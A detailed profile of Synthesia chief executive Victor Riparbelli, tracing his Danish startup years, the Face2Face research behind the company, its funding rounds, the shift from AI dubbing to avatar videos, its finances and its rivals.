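# Victor Riparbelli: from Copenhagen startups to chief executive of Synthesia

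## Early work in Copenhagen and the move to London

Victor Riparbelli is a Danish entrepreneur and the chief executive of Synthesia, a London company he co-founded in 2017. Synthesia sells software for making videos without a camera. A customer types a script and picks a presenter and a language, and the program produces a video of the presenter speaking it. Large companies use it mainly to train staff and bring in new hires. Investors recently valued the business at $4 billion, according to *Victor Riparbelli*, an interview on the website of GV, one of those investors.

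The presenter in such a video is an AI avatar, a computer-generated figure that speaks a typed script and is usually modelled on a real person. According to Lekhi (2025) in *Synthesia*, a company profile for Contrary Research, one model turns the text into speech and another animates the avatar's face to match the sound. Customers can use a ready-made avatar or order one of themselves. Riparbelli said on The TED AI Show's *How AI digital doppelgängers could change the way we communicate* (2024) that the split between the two was roughly even, and that a personal avatar needed three or four minutes of footage from a webcam, a phone or a studio.

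Avatars are one kind of synthetic media, which means video, sound or images that AI has generated or altered. Accel, another Synthesia investor, recalls that the company was already using that term for its field in 2018, when few people said "generative AI". A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, usually without their consent. The techniques overlap heavily, and the difference between an avatar of a real person and a deepfake of the same person is mostly whether that person agreed.

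Young technology companies pay for their growth by selling new shares to investors in funding rounds. The rounds are named, in rough order, pre-seed, seed, Series A, Series B and so on. A company's valuation is its share price in the latest round multiplied by its number of shares, and a private company valued at $1 billion or more is called a unicorn. Synthesia raised $200 million at a $4 billion valuation in its Series E round of January 2026, so investors in that round bought about a twentieth of the company (if the $4 billion includes the new money, as such figures usually do).

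### Web shops, a degree and a semester at Stanford

At 17, Riparbelli ran his first business, setting up online shops for other people. In Sifted's *Synthesia CEO Victor Riparbelli* (2025), a lunch interview, he recalled that local firms expected to pay thousands to get online. He would spend a few hours setting up an account for them with Shopify, which supplies ready-made web shops, and charge for the work. Companies House's *Company Overview for SYNTHESIA LIMITED (10933652)*, an entry in the British company register, lists him as Victor Riparbelli Rasmussen, born in September 1991. He would therefore have been setting up the shops in around 2008 or 2009.

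Riparbelli gave much the same account in Starter Story's *We Built AI That Can Turn Any Text Into Video*. He said he had built websites for local businesses in his teens and had been around startups for almost a decade before Synthesia. The dates are consistent, but both accounts are his own and neither names a customer.

The work involved little programming. Riparbelli told Sifted that he had never been a great coder but was "very good at slapping stuff together". He had expected to become a musician and still makes electronic music.

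Riparbelli has a bachelor's degree from the IT University of Copenhagen. Sifted describes the subject as computer science and business, while Accel's *Synthesia*, a short company profile, gives it as computer science and business informatics, the study of how organisations use computer systems. One list of entrepreneurs names the University of Copenhagen, a separate institution, but this is almost certainly wrong, since Riparbelli himself named the IT University when he spoke to GV. The Sifted and Accel profiles also name the IT University, but they add only a little support because journalists and investors tend to get details of a founder's education from the founder.

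None of these accounts gives a date for the degree, but his age suggests the early 2010s. If he was involved in startups for most of a decade, he must have been studying and working at the same time for part of it.

The degree included a semester at Stanford University in California. Short profiles sometimes list Stanford beside Copenhagen as a place where he studied, which can suggest he spent longer there. He told Sifted that the teaching was "super boring", but the other students impressed him. He told GV that they had very large and rather crazy ideas, and that being among them made him realise he wanted to build a company. The episode notes for the interview podcast Executive Decisions also describe the semester as a turning point.

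Riparbelli also came to have a low opinion of ambition in Denmark. He told Sifted that it is a great place but has "very little drive or ambition" and that everyone is coasting. He was milder with GV, saying only that Stanford had a different level of ambition from the one he was used to. This is one man's impression, and Stanford students are a poor comparison for a whole country because the university selects them partly for drive. One Copenhagen firm that employed him is also a counterexample, having started ten companies in its first three years.

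### Founders and the Danish startups

That firm was Founders, which opened in 2012. Riparbelli worked there, which is what he means when he mentions "a stint at Founders" to Starter Story. He did not found the firm, and he is not among the partners listed in *Founders*, a profile on the startup recruitment site The Hub.

Founders was a venture studio, a firm that starts and staffs companies itself rather than only investing in them. Its partners preferred "startup studio" or even "startup factory". A normal venture-capital firm buys shares in companies that entrepreneurs bring to it, and an incubator helps people who already have a project. At Founders, as partner Simon Sylvest explained in Oresund Startups' *An inside look at Scandinavia's largest startup studio*, the staff came up with a concept, tested it and built it while looking for the co-founders who would eventually run it.

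Wellfound's *Founders careers*, a recruitment page, lists the stages of a venture: idea, concept, prototype, "minimum viable product" (the simplest version that real customers can use), full product and separate company. Founders paid for every project during its first 12 to 24 months so that the team could spend its time building instead of raising money. The same specialists worked on one venture after another, and the partners bet that people who start companies repeatedly get better at it.

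The studio, Founders, financed itself through an evergreen fund, which has no end date. Most venture-capital funds are partnerships with a fixed life, at the end of which the managers have to sell their holdings and return the money. Founders' partners could keep a company for as long as they liked, and did not have to raise a new fund every few years.

Stefano Zorzi, another partner, told Oresund Startups that after three years Founders had created ten companies, of which one had been sold and one had closed. Its ventures included Pleo, which makes software for business expenses. Zorzi concluded that the concept worked. Three years is early to say so, because the studio paid each company's bills for the first year or two, and a company doesn't usually close while someone else is paying its bills. Still, Founders was an unusual place for an employee in his early twenties to work, because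 he could have watched several companies begin, including some that failed, rather than the one he would have seen at an ordinary startup.

Riparbelli's role there is much less clear. The only description of it is in *Founder's Parade*, a student post on UBC Blogs, which says he worked in product marketing, deciding whom a product is for and how to present it. The post lists the chatbot GPT-4 among its sources, so this detail could be unsupported chatbot output. It is plausible for someone with a half-technical, half-business degree, but it is not established. The dates are also uncertain. If he worked there before he left Denmark, as his account implies, it was sometime between 2012 and 2016.

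He worked for several other Danish startups, and at one company he met Steffen Tjerrild, who later co-founded Synthesia with him. In LDV Capital's *Building the Leading AI Video Communications Platform For Business*, the transcript of a talk with an early investor, Riparbelli described these years as a number of smaller projects that taught him he loved building products but was not excited by accounting programs and business processes. He didn't say which job had put him off, though expenses software like Pleo's seems to fit.

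### London and virtual reality

Riparbelli considered moving to the United States, but he told GV that the easiest way to get a visa was through a job at a big company, and he did not want to work for one. He moved to London instead in 2016 because it seemed like a good place to build a virtual-reality company.

Virtual reality (VR) uses a headset to replace what the wearer sees with computer-generated surroundings. Augmented reality (AR) adds computer images to a view of the real world. Both were fashionable in 2016, and investors were putting a lot of money into them. Riparbelli told LDV Capital that he wanted to combine science fiction, new technology and the creative arts. VR, unlike accounting software, offered all three.

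Riparbelli has given two accounts of why he moved to London. He told Starter Story that he went to pursue an interest in VR, AR and AI. In interviews with GV and LDV Capital, he mentions only VR and AR as the attraction and describes encountering AI video after he arrived. The second version is more likely, because it is more detailed and the founder of an AI company would have little reason to leave out an early interest in AI. It also makes him look less far-sighted, since it means he moved for a technology he soon gave up and came across AI video by accident.

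Sifted says that Riparbelli worked in London as a VR consultant, while Accel describes the same period as a year of exploring startup ideas in VR, AR and AI. The two accounts are compatible, since consulting would have given him an income while he looked for a company to start. He says he was involved in many VR and AR projects, but does not name clients, describe what he built for them, or mention a VR company of his own.

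After a while he decided that VR was "cool" but that "the market isn't there". He told LDV Capital that people were curious about it and businesses would pay for experiments. Two or three years later, they had tried it, found the experience poor, and did not want to spend the working day in a headset. Early orders would therefore have made demand look stronger than it was.

Riparbelli has since made this a rule for his own business. If a customer offered $300,000 for avatars in VR, he advises, keep asking why, five times if necessary, until it is clear whether the customer has a real problem or just wants to try something new. He says the real test for subscription software sold to businesses comes at renewal, 12 months after the first sale.

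This account involves some hindsight. By his own timetable, the disappointment with VR set in around 2018 or 2019, but he had moved on by 2017, so he can't have been reacting to it when he left. He probably saw early signs in his own projects or found something that excited him more, and the later slump then proved him right. He offers no sales figures or lost contracts from the time that would settle the matter.

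Riparbelli made contacts through his VR work, including Matthias Niessner, a computer-vision professor whose research on AI-generated video came to absorb him. He was trying to put together a team by about March 2017, a date inferred from those he gave Starter Story.

### Coincall

Riparbelli apparently had a second venture while he was starting Synthesia. Lekhi reports that he co-founded Coincall, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and sold it in 2019 to concentrate on Synthesia. Such trackers follow the prices of the digital currencies a user owns and show their total value.

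The app certainly existed. AlternativeTo's *Coincall Alternatives*, a page in a software directory, describes it as a free program that tracked Bitcoin, Ethereum and 1,000 other currencies, but does not name the people behind it. UBC Blogs also calls Riparbelli a co-founder, with the same weakness as before. He does not mention Coincall in his interviews with Sifted, GV or Starter Story, though he told Starter Story that he and his partners had made money on Bitcoin at about that time.

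Riparbelli was probably involved in Coincall, but Lekhi is the only source for its sale and gives neither a buyer nor a price. The app was free and had many competitors, so it may not have sold for much. If the year given for the sale is right, Riparbelli kept a side business for well over a year after he became a director of Synthesia on 25 August 2017, according to Companies House.

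## Founding Synthesia: the research, the team and the first investors

Face2Face drew Riparbelli away from virtual reality. The system let one person control another person's face in an existing video. Five computer scientists, including Matthias Niessner, presented the research at a conference in 2016. A volunteer pulled faces in front of an ordinary webcam, and a well-known person in a YouTube clip appeared to pull the same faces about a tenth of a second later. The clips included speeches by Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin.

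### How Face2Face worked

Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues (2020), in *Face2Face*, the version of the paper now online, start from a three-dimensional model of a human face, a mesh of about 53,000 points. The model treats any particular face as the average face plus adjustments, with 80 numbers for its shape, 80 for the colouring of the skin and 76 for the expression. Leaving colour aside, the formula is:

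face = average face + identity adjustments + expression adjustments

Identity and expression are separate terms, so the program can change one and leave the other alone.

The program first finds the numbers that fit the model to the person in the target video. It draws the model face, compares the drawing with a real frame, changes the numbers to reduce the mismatch, and repeats. The mismatch is a weighted sum of the colour difference at each pixel, the distance between landmarks (such as the corners of the mouth) and the matching points on the model, and a penalty for faces far from the average. The penalty stops the program from settling on a deformed face. The program also estimates the lighting and the position of the head. It processes six frames together in about 20 seconds. The person's expression varies across the frames, which helps the program distinguish the face itself from its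 expressions.

During the live performance, the program tracks both faces in the same way. It measures how each small triangle of the volunteer's face has moved from its resting position, then finds the 76 expression numbers that would make the target's face move as similarly as possible.

The inside of the mouth needs separate treatment. Some earlier systems pasted in the volunteer's mouth or drew a generic set of teeth, and neither looked right. Face2Face searches the target's own footage for a frame with a similar mouth shape and warps it to fit. It then draws the altered face under the estimated lighting and blends it into the original frame, leaving the sound unchanged. A desktop computer with a powerful graphics card could do this about 28 times a second. The system had trouble with beards, long hair, hard shadows and clips too short to contain enough mouth shapes.

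Face2Face ran in real time, fitting a hand-built statistical model to each video frame by numerical optimisation. Riparbelli told LDV Capital that it was "a neural network producing photorealistic video in real time", but it did not use a neural network, which learns its task from examples. The mistake is understandable because Niessner's later work and Synthesia's own product did use deep learning, which relies on neural networks.

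He also called it the first time the world had seen this kind of technology. Thies and colleagues claim only that theirs was the first real-time system to need nothing more than ordinary video. They cite a 1997 program that re-animated mouths to match new audio, and a 2015 one that altered actors' faces to fit a dubbed soundtrack. In the paper, which inspired Synthesia, they also suggest using their system for foreign-language dubbing, which became the company's first product.

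### A thesis about cost

"I just felt like I saw magic," Riparbelli told Accel about first seeing the research. He based his business case on the idea, which he described to LDV Capital, that the money, time and skill needed to make one more piece of content would fall to zero. This had already happened to text, since anyone can write and distribute a book from a bedroom, and to music, where samples and virtual instruments let one person recreate almost any song on a laptop. Video still needed cameras, studios and actors, and he expected software to replace them.

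The second half of the thesis was that video made by software would also be programmable, so each viewer could get a different version or interact with the video. Riparbelli compares this to the move from printed newspapers to websites, which at first showed the same information as the printed page and then added links, comments and constant updates.

The comparison with music works better for equipment than for skill. A laptop can replace a recording studio, but a good song still takes talent and time, as a good film presumably does.

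Riparbelli was already describing both halves of this thesis in 2019, before the company had much success, so hindsight alone doesn't explain the version he gave in 2025, when it was worth billions. In 2019 he told the technology news site TechCrunch that companies could make ten times as much video for a tenth of the cost (Butcher, 2019). In September of that year, FEED Magazine's *Synthesia AI* reported his plans for news bulletins assembled for each viewer and videos that could answer questions.

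### The founders

Riparbelli told Starter Story that Synthesia officially began in November 2017, after eight months of trying to assemble a team and raise money. The company register lists him as a director from that August, so he may be counting from when all the founders had joined.

Riparbelli supplied the idea and became chief executive. He first recruited Steffen Tjerrild, his former colleague from Denmark, who was living in Africa and moved to London a few months later. Tjerrild became chief operating officer. Riparbelli says the two had complementary skills, but neither was a computer-vision researcher, so they still needed someone who could build the technology.

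Niessner was the obvious candidate, but he took many months to persuade. Face2Face had earned him an invitation to Jimmy Kimmel's American talk show, and plenty of people wanted to start a company with him. Most proposed "Snapchat-filter" apps, which alter a user's face for fun, and he wasn't convinced. Riparbelli and Tjerrild offered a new way of producing video, a bigger and much less certain business. Niessner also stayed in academia. He had been at Stanford when he worked on Face2Face, and *HeadOn* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up paper he co-wrote, lists his address as the Technical University of Munich.

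Lourdes Agapito, a computer-vision professor at University College London, agreed after Niessner did. Riparbelli says little about her part, except to call the two of them among the world's leading professors in the field. Lekhi cites an investor who credits Agapito and Niessner with leading the research team that built the company's AI models. The professors must also have made the company more credible, because Riparbelli and Tjerrild were 26 and, as Riparbelli admits, had unimpressive CVs.

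The founders also hired Jon Starck, then head of research at Foundry, which makes visual-effects software for film. His experience suited the early product, which borrowed its general approach from high-end visual effects and tried to automate the work.

Lekhi lists a fifth founder, Lasse Korsgaard, but doesn't state his role. Riparbelli names only four, and AssemblyAI's *Synthesia co-founder and CEO Victor Riparbelli shares his insights* describes the founders as two AI researchers and two Danish entrepreneurs. Korsgaard may have been involved early on, but the evidence for four founders is stronger.

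### Bitcoin, refusals and Mark Cuban

The founders funded the company's first seven months with their profits from Bitcoin. Riparbelli says the money had almost run out by the end, but he does not say how much there was.

Riparbelli told Starter Story that 73 funds refused to invest before the pre-seed round closed. By 2025 he was telling LDV Capital that almost 100 investors had refused, and The VC Corner, Executive Decisions and Hindustan Times' *'They called it a crazy sci-fi idea'* (2026) all put the number above 100. The figure of 73 is the most believable because it is exact, comes from an earlier interview, and refers to one kind of investor and one round. The larger totals might include wealthy individuals or refusals during the next round, but such counts also tend to rise in retelling as a company grows.

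Investors had reasons to hesitate, since Synthesia had no product and no revenue. Few venture capitalists make videos, so most had never had the problem it promised to solve, and Riparbelli says they found the idea cool but not commercially interesting. News coverage of the technology in 2017 was mostly about deepfakes, which did not help Synthesia raise money. Riparbelli told Upstarts Media that "the problem with fringe ideas is that most of them are wrong", and an investor meeting two men with a slide deck had little evidence that this idea was different.

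The exception was Mark Cuban, an American billionaire who owned the Dallas Mavericks basketball team and invested in startups on the television show Shark Tank. The founders had put him on a list of rich people who understood both media and technology, but had no way to reach him. In 2014, hackers had broken into Sony's film business and leaked many of its emails, and Sony was involved in Shark Tank. Tjerrild downloaded the leaked emails and found Cuban's address in them. Cuban answered within minutes, and Riparbelli at first thought Tjerrild was playing a joke on him. Evan Nisselson of LDV Capital called the approach "a great hustle". When Riparbelli tells the story, he passes over the fact that Tjerrild was searching stolen private correspondence.

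A long exchange of emails followed, without a meeting or phone call. Riparbelli told LDV Capital that it lasted 10 hours. He told Starter Story that it lasted 16, and that Cuban agreed to invest $1 million at four in the morning, London time. According to The VC Corner, Cuban wired the money after 14 hours, but it is more likely that he had only promised it by then, since investors normally sign documents before paying. Riparbelli says the whole $1 million came from Cuban, while Lekhi describes a $1 million round that included an investment from him.

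The date of the first funding has also shifted. Riparbelli told AssemblyAI that it came in 2020, but this must be a mistake, because journalists were already describing Cuban as a backer in April 2019. Seven months from November 2017 would be about June 2018, when Riparbelli was still 26, the age he gives in this story.

Riparbelli says that Cuban had already implemented Face2Face at home, so he didn't need persuading that AI video was coming and only had to decide whether to bet on this team. Other investors had to be persuaded about AI video before they would consider the founders. Riparbelli concludes that founders should look for people who already share their view of the future. That may well be right, but because Cuban already believed in AI video, his investment was weak evidence that the pitch had improved.

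The company still needed money. Innovate UK, a British government body that funds new technology, also invested in 2018. When Riparbelli and Tjerrild met Nisselson that November, Riparbelli had been fundraising for nine months and, he says, had made every common mistake. He talked so fast that Nisselson asked him to slow down by about 15%.

LDV Capital led the $3.1 million seed round, announced on 25 April 2019, and Cuban invested again. *Synthesia raises $3.1 million to deliver the first AI video synthesis platform* (2019), published by Seedcamp, one of the funds in the round, lists the new investors. They included the venture firm MMC Ventures, the advertising executive Nigel Morris and Taavet Hinrikus, co-founder of the money-transfer company TransferWise. Tjerrild told the language-industry publication Slator that the money would pay for more research and for bringing the first product,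 ENACT, to market, but he would not disclose the valuation.

Seedcamp also lists early customers, including the consulting firm Accenture, the advertising group McCann Worldgroup and the Dallas Mavericks. This customer list is less substantial than it looks, because Cuban owned the Mavericks and Lekhi describes these companies as experimenting with the software.

### Dubbing a newsreader and a footballer

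ENACT used AI to dub videos, altering the speaker's mouth to match a translation of their speech. A customer supplied a video of someone talking, and a voice actor performed the script in another language. Synthesia built a digital version of the original speaker's face and animated it to fit the new voice. The actor was necessary because software could not yet copy voices reliably. The person in the video also had to look straight at the camera. The same tools could swap a name, city or product in a video, so an advertiser could address each viewer separately.

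A newsreader is close to ideal for this because the job consists of facing a camera and talking. For Synthesia's first public demonstration, in November 2018, Matthew Amroliwala, who speaks only English, read a script in the studio of Click, the BBC's technology programme. Speakers of Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi read the same phrases, and the software reshaped Amroliwala's lips to match theirs, according to the BBC's page about the film. The arrangement resembles Face2Face, with the foreign speakers in the volunteer's place and the newsreader as the target.

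The BBC showed the result as part of a series on fake news. A companion film warned that the technique, though designed for dubbing, had strong potential for deception. That week, the librarian Price (2018) reproduced the BBC's description in *Deepfake and Facial Mapping are Seen, Discussed in Two New BBC News Videos*, including the sentence "The technique is known as deepfake". The BBC's own page now has nearly the same text without the word "deepfake". The BBC does not explain the difference, and it may have had two versions.

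The second demonstration reached far more people. On 9 April 2019 the charity Malaria No More UK released a 55-second appeal in which David Beckham, the retired footballer, seemed to speak nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. The advertising agency R/GA London created it with the production company Ridley Scott Associates. Beckham read his lines in English from a teleprompter, in essentially one shot. In the film, viewers hear other people's voices, including those of malaria survivors and doctors, while Beckham's mouth follows their words. The charity invited viewers to add their own voices to a "voice petition" before a conference that October on funding the fight against malaria.

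Seedcamp counted more than 400 million impressions within about two weeks, while *How we made David Beckham speak 9 languages* (Sodji, 2024), an article on Synthesia's website, gives over 800 million. An impression is one display of an item on a screen, so the number of people who watched was certainly lower. *The Voice Petition*, an entry on the website of D&AD, a design and advertising awards body, credits the petition with record funding of $14.01 billion. This claim is hard to believe, and the entry gives no evidence for it.

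Press reactions were mixed, often within one article. Davies (2019), in *David Beckham 'speaks' 9 languages for new campaign to end malaria*, presented the Beckham film to ABC News readers as a clever charity campaign, but Butcher wrote that it had "spooked a lot of people". Oakes (2019) covered the film for the trade magazine Campaign in *Did you know David Beckham speaks nine languages?*. He called the technology controversial and reported fears that people could use Synthesia's software to doctor videos of politicians. He also quoted the British MP Damian Collins, who had called deepfakes "one of the most serious threats that democracy faces". Collins was talking about deepfakes in general, and Oakes named nobody who objected to the Beckham film itself.

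Some of the coverage also wrongly described the voices as synthetic, when they were real and the software had altered only Beckham's face. Oakes wrote of "deepfake" voice technology, and *The age of synthetic content raises the trust bar yet again*, a commentary by an advertising executive (Blandford, 2019), reported "deep unease" that the charity had synthesised Beckham's voice.

Synthesia responded to the worries by promising to work only with people who had consented. It also did not release its software for download, so that strangers could not use it to make a politician appear to say something they hadn't said. Riparbelli told Butcher that the company was working with governments and media organisations on public awareness and technical safeguards. Butcher added, "Well, let's hope so…"

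## From dubbing to avatars: the growth of Synthesia

The Beckham film made Synthesia well known, but dubbing never became much of a business. Riparbelli told GV that the company ran the service for three years, and that two people with PhDs needed about 10 days to produce a 30-second clip.

### Giving up on dubbing

Unlike most software companies, which write a program once and sell it many times, Synthesia needed more labour from scarce specialists for each new customer. Riparbelli told LDV Capital that to grow, the company would have had to become a visual-effects studio with its own technology. He thought this could have been a decent business, but it was not the one the founders had set out to build. Sales were also slow, according to Seedcamp, but selling an imperfect product gave the founders contacts and taught them about the market.

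The founders then asked hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, why they did or didn't make videos. The people who made none were the most interesting. Many had office jobs and wanted to make videos, but their bosses would not give them a budget and they could not use a camera or editing software. Most of the videos they had in mind were just a person facing the camera and explaining something.

Software can generate a talking head much more easily than a film scene. Talking heads also avoided a problem with dubbing, which required the speaker to face the camera. Dubbing customers sent in existing footage, but Synthesia could film the person behind an avatar itself and tell them where to look.

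The office workers also had lower standards than film studios. They were already sending colleagues PDFs and PowerPoint slides, so an avatar video only had to be better than those. A slightly stiff presenter would have ruined an advertisement but might still improve on a 20-page policy document.

Riparbelli tends to oversell video's advantage over text. In 2021 he told London TechWatch, without giving a source, that video was nine times as effective as text for educating and communicating with people. No such figure can hold in general, because people can skim or search a document but mostly can't do the same with a video. His commercial argument depends only on the weaker claim that many employees would rather watch a short video than read.

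Riparbelli has given two accounts of Synthesia's move from dubbing to avatars. In the LDV Capital version, the founders went looking for users, while in the GV version, large companies began contacting Synthesia unexpectedly in around 2021. Both may have happened, but 2021 is too late for the decision to switch, since LDV Capital recalls showing one of the first avatars at its conference in 2019 and Synthesia opened its avatar product to the public the following year. Riparbelli told AssemblyAI that the turning point was 2020, which fits better.

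### The public beta

Synthesia released the product, called STUDIO, as a public beta (an early version open to anyone) in the summer of 2020. In a web browser, users chose an avatar modelled on a real actor, picked a language and a voice, and typed a script. Riparbelli told London TechWatch that a video took three minutes to make on average and cost roughly $1. By early 2021 the software worked in 40 languages, and individuals could subscribe for $30 a month. Anyone who wanted an avatar of themselves had to supply about five minutes of footage, from which the software learned how they moved and looked as they spoke.

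Much of the image generation relied on generative adversarial networks, according to The Batch, an AI newsletter. These are pairs of neural networks trained together. One produces images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, which trains the first to make more convincing images.

The advertising group WPP, an early customer, ordered training videos of about five minutes each in English, Mandarin and Spanish, in which the avatar addressed each of 50,000 employees by name. Doing this with a film crew would have been too expensive. Futurism, summarising a report in Wired, called the results a bit jarring but shared Synthesia's assumption that training videos need only be "good enough".

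Lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic stopped ordinary filming and forced companies to move their training online. Riparbelli acknowledged that the pandemic sped up adoption. It probably explains some of Synthesia's early sales, but not the switch from dubbing to avatars, because the company had begun work on avatars before the pandemic.

Synthesia continued its celebrity work alongside the office videos. For the crisp brand Lay's, it built an avatar of the footballer Lionel Messi that delivered personalised messages. Riparbelli said there were 650 million video variations, but also that fans had generated hundreds of thousands of videos, so 650 million is presumably the number of possible combinations.

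### The road to $1 billion

FirstMark Capital, a New York venture firm, led Synthesia's $12.5 million Series A in April 2021, according to *Synthesia announces $12.5M Series A to replace cameras with code* (2021), a notice from UCLB, University College London's commercial arm. Riparbelli told the trade publication Slator that the company had thousands of customers in 40 countries, but he declined to disclose the valuation (*AI video generation startup Synthesia raises USD 12.5m*, 2021).

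Eight months later the long-established Silicon Valley investor Kleiner Perkins led a $50 million Series B, and GV invested for the first time. Synthesia then had 60 employees. More than 35 partners at the accounting firm EY used avatars of themselves for internal messages and sales, according to UK Tech News' *Synthesia secures £37.7 million Series B investment led by Kleiner Perkins* (2021). Riparbelli was still interested in film and talked about people making Hollywood-grade video on a laptop. The company was building a London studio to record detailed three-dimensional data on human movement, and income from office videos would fund the research in the meantime.

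Synthesia reached a $1 billion valuation in June 2023, when Accel led its $90 million Series C. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, also invested through its venture arm. According to Lekhi, Synthesia had over 4,000 customers in 2021 and over 50,000 by mid-2023. The valuation therefore came to about $20,000 per customer, or 55 years of a $30-a-month subscription. Investors must have been paying for the company's large corporate accounts and future growth.

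Synthesia's product gave some reason to expect growth. Riparbelli says he first thought the camera was the main nuisance in making videos, then learned that customers were at least as frustrated by problems that came up after filming, such as a fluffed line or a renamed product. With an avatar, they could correct the script and generate the video again, much as they would edit a Word document. Companies that frequently change their products and policies have a reason to keep paying for that.

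Enthusiasm for AI surely helped too, since ChatGPT had appeared only seven months earlier. But the price looks reasonable in hindsight. The Series C investors paid about 17 times the next year's revenue, which was $58.3 million in 2024, and revenue then nearly doubled again.

### Adobe's offer and the $4 billion round

The venture firm NEA led Synthesia's $180 million Series D in January 2025, which valued the company at $2.1 billion. In April, Adobe bought a small stake through its venture arm, reportedly for £10 million.

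Adobe later tried to buy the whole company. The Times reported on 23 October 2025 that Synthesia had rejected a $3 billion offer and chosen to stay independent, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI video startup Synthesia reportedly raises $200M at $4B valuation* (2025). The Times also reported that talks with Meta, the owner of Facebook, had not led to a deal. The technology publication The Information reported that Adobe and Synthesia could not agree on a price, according to eWeek's *Synthesia Secures $200M Funding at $4B Valuation*. These accounts could both be true, because Synthesia might have preferred independence to $3 billion but accepted a higher offer. The refusal was also less risky than it sounds if the founders already knew that other investors would value Synthesia at $4 billion.

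Those investors took part in the $200 million Series E, which GV led. Some sources date the round to October 2025 and others to January 2026. Forbes reported it on 29 October 2025, and UKTN's *Synthesia valued at $4bn after new funding round, reports say* (2025) described it as closed, based on that report. Synthesia made no official statement until 26 January 2026, when its head of corporate affairs announced the round (Voica, 2026, *Synthesia raises $200 million Series E at $4 billion valuation*). The parties most likely struck the deal in the autumn and announced it in January.

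Before the Series D, Synthesia had raised about $157 million in total, and it lost $59 million in 2024 alone. Yet it ended that year with net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) of $197.4 million, according to Telecompaper's *Synthesia revenue grows 94% to USD 113.2 million in 2025*, so much of the Series D money must have arrived before Synthesia announced the round in January 2025. During 2025, net assets rose by another $156 million despite a $70 million loss, which implies roughly $226 million of new money. The rest of the Series D and Adobe's stake were too small to supply all of that, so a good part of the Series E had probably arrived by the end of December.

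### Revenue, losses and recurring revenue

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $58.3 million | $113.2 million |
| Loss before tax | $59.2 million | $69.9 million |
| Loss as a share of revenue | 102% | 62% |
| Net assets at year end | $197.4 million | $353.8 million |

Synthesia lost more money in 2025 than in 2024, but its revenue grew much faster than its loss. Its spending per dollar of revenue fell from about $2.02 in 2024 to $1.62 in 2025, as is usual for a software company that is still expanding. The company remains a long way from profit. If losses stayed at the 2025 level, its net assets would cover them for about five years.

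Synthesia and its investors more often quote annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions in force at a given time. Revenue in the accounts includes only what the company earned during the year. In October 2025, Riparbelli announced that Synthesia had added $2 million of ARR in one day. A $2 million annual subscription that began in the middle of that month would have contributed only about $400,000 to revenue for 2025.

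ARR passed $100 million in April 2025, according to LDV Capital, and Seedcamp's *Synthesia raises $200M Series E at $4B valuation* (2026) puts it at $150 million the following January. Treating the January figure as 2025 sales would overstate them by about a third, since revenue that year was $113.2 million. That revenue is consistent with the ARR figures, because ARR would have averaged about $125 million between April and January if it rose steadily, and it was lower at the start of 2025.

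The consistency counts in Riparbelli's favour because he has accused other startup founders of lying (Konrad, 2026, *Synthesia's Victor Riparbelli On AI Video, Fringe Ideas, And Startup Lies*). Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is easy to inflate, since companies choose how to calculate it.

The accounts also help to explain the rise in valuation. Investors valued Synthesia at 36 times its 2024 revenue in the Series D and 35 times its 2025 revenue in the Series E. Both multiples were very generous, but the valuation nearly doubled because the business had nearly doubled. Synthesia's target for the end of 2026 was ARR of $200 million, according to Invezz's *Synthesia raises $200M at $4B valuation with Nvidia, Alphabet among backers* (2026). That would be growth of a third from January, much slower than in 2025.

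Little of the recent growth has come from new customers. Synthesia had about 55,000 customers in late 2024 and 60,000 in January 2026, while average revenue per customer rose from roughly $1,100 to $1,900 a year. Existing customers seem to be buying more. The food company Mondelēz made 30,000 videos with the software in 2025, according to eWeek. Synthesia also counts more than 90% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, among its users. That figure is less informative because it includes companies where only one department subscribes.

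### Running the company in 2026

Riparbelli's main rule as chief executive is "utility over novelty", a more general form of his lesson from virtual reality. He told GV that Synthesia shuts down projects that are innovation for its own sake. It works instead on dull features, such as tools for collaborating on videos, which matter a lot to someone who has to make five videos a week.

Riparbelli told AssemblyAI that most of Synthesia's value lay in its AI models in the early years, but he expects their share to fall as the company adds permissions, publishing tools and compliance with security standards. He admits that the company has sometimes moved too early or too late on new technologies.

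The rule is sensible but hard to apply. In 2018, most investors saw avatars as a novelty. Riparbelli's test is whether customers renew, and nobody can yet apply it to his largest current bet, video that can converse with viewers.

After the Series E, Riparbelli told GV about a forthcoming product called Skills, which would let sales trainees practise on an AI customer and let employers check what they had learned. He said that people in the early rollouts loved it, partly because they could ask stupid questions without a manager watching. This is plausible, but it comes from the company selling the product. By November 2026 Synthesia's website offered similar role-plays under the name Sessions, along with surveys in which an avatar interviews employees or customers. Outside developers can also put a live avatar into their own websites, according to Synthesia's *Interactive Avatar API*. Riparbelli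 expects conversational video to make up most of what customers create within five years.

Synthesia has also made ordinary videos easier to produce. In October 2026 it launched Syren, which turns a request typed in a chat window into a finished video. Synthesia advertises in *Introducing Syren* that the result will match the look, motion and pacing of a company's brand. Syren became available inside ChatGPT the same month. On 18 November Synthesia announced a similar link to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, where users can describe a video or supply a document, slide deck or spreadsheet to base it on.

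These links follow from the 2020 decision, since customers no longer even need to learn Synthesia's editor. They also carry a risk, because a customer who orders videos through ChatGPT has less reason to care which company makes them, and OpenAI, which owns ChatGPT, has its own video models.

### Rivals

HeyGen, an American company founded in 2020, sells a similar product to Synthesia's. Lekhi reports that its talking avatars became popular for marketing and social media, and that investors valued it at $500 million in June 2024, about a quarter of Synthesia's valuation seven months later. HeyGen and similar companies threaten Synthesia most at the cheap end of the market, where a user can switch in an afternoon. Synthesia's customer numbers are flat, which may mean that it is already losing some of these users or has stopped trying to win them. A bank with thousands of training videos, approved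 avatars and security checks in place would find it much harder to leave.

General video models, which generate whole scenes from a written description, with or without a presenter, pose a different problem. In 2025 Riparbelli told LDV Capital that they were not yet good enough for serious work, citing six-fingered hands and actors who changed from one shot to the next, but said they were getting closer. Investors have been keener on AI video. Bloomberg reported in December 2026 that Higgsfield, another AI video startup, was close to raising money at a valuation of about $15 billion, triple its valuation in August and almost four times Synthesia's in its latest round (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI video startup Higgsfield nears a $15bn valuation, Bloomberg reports*).

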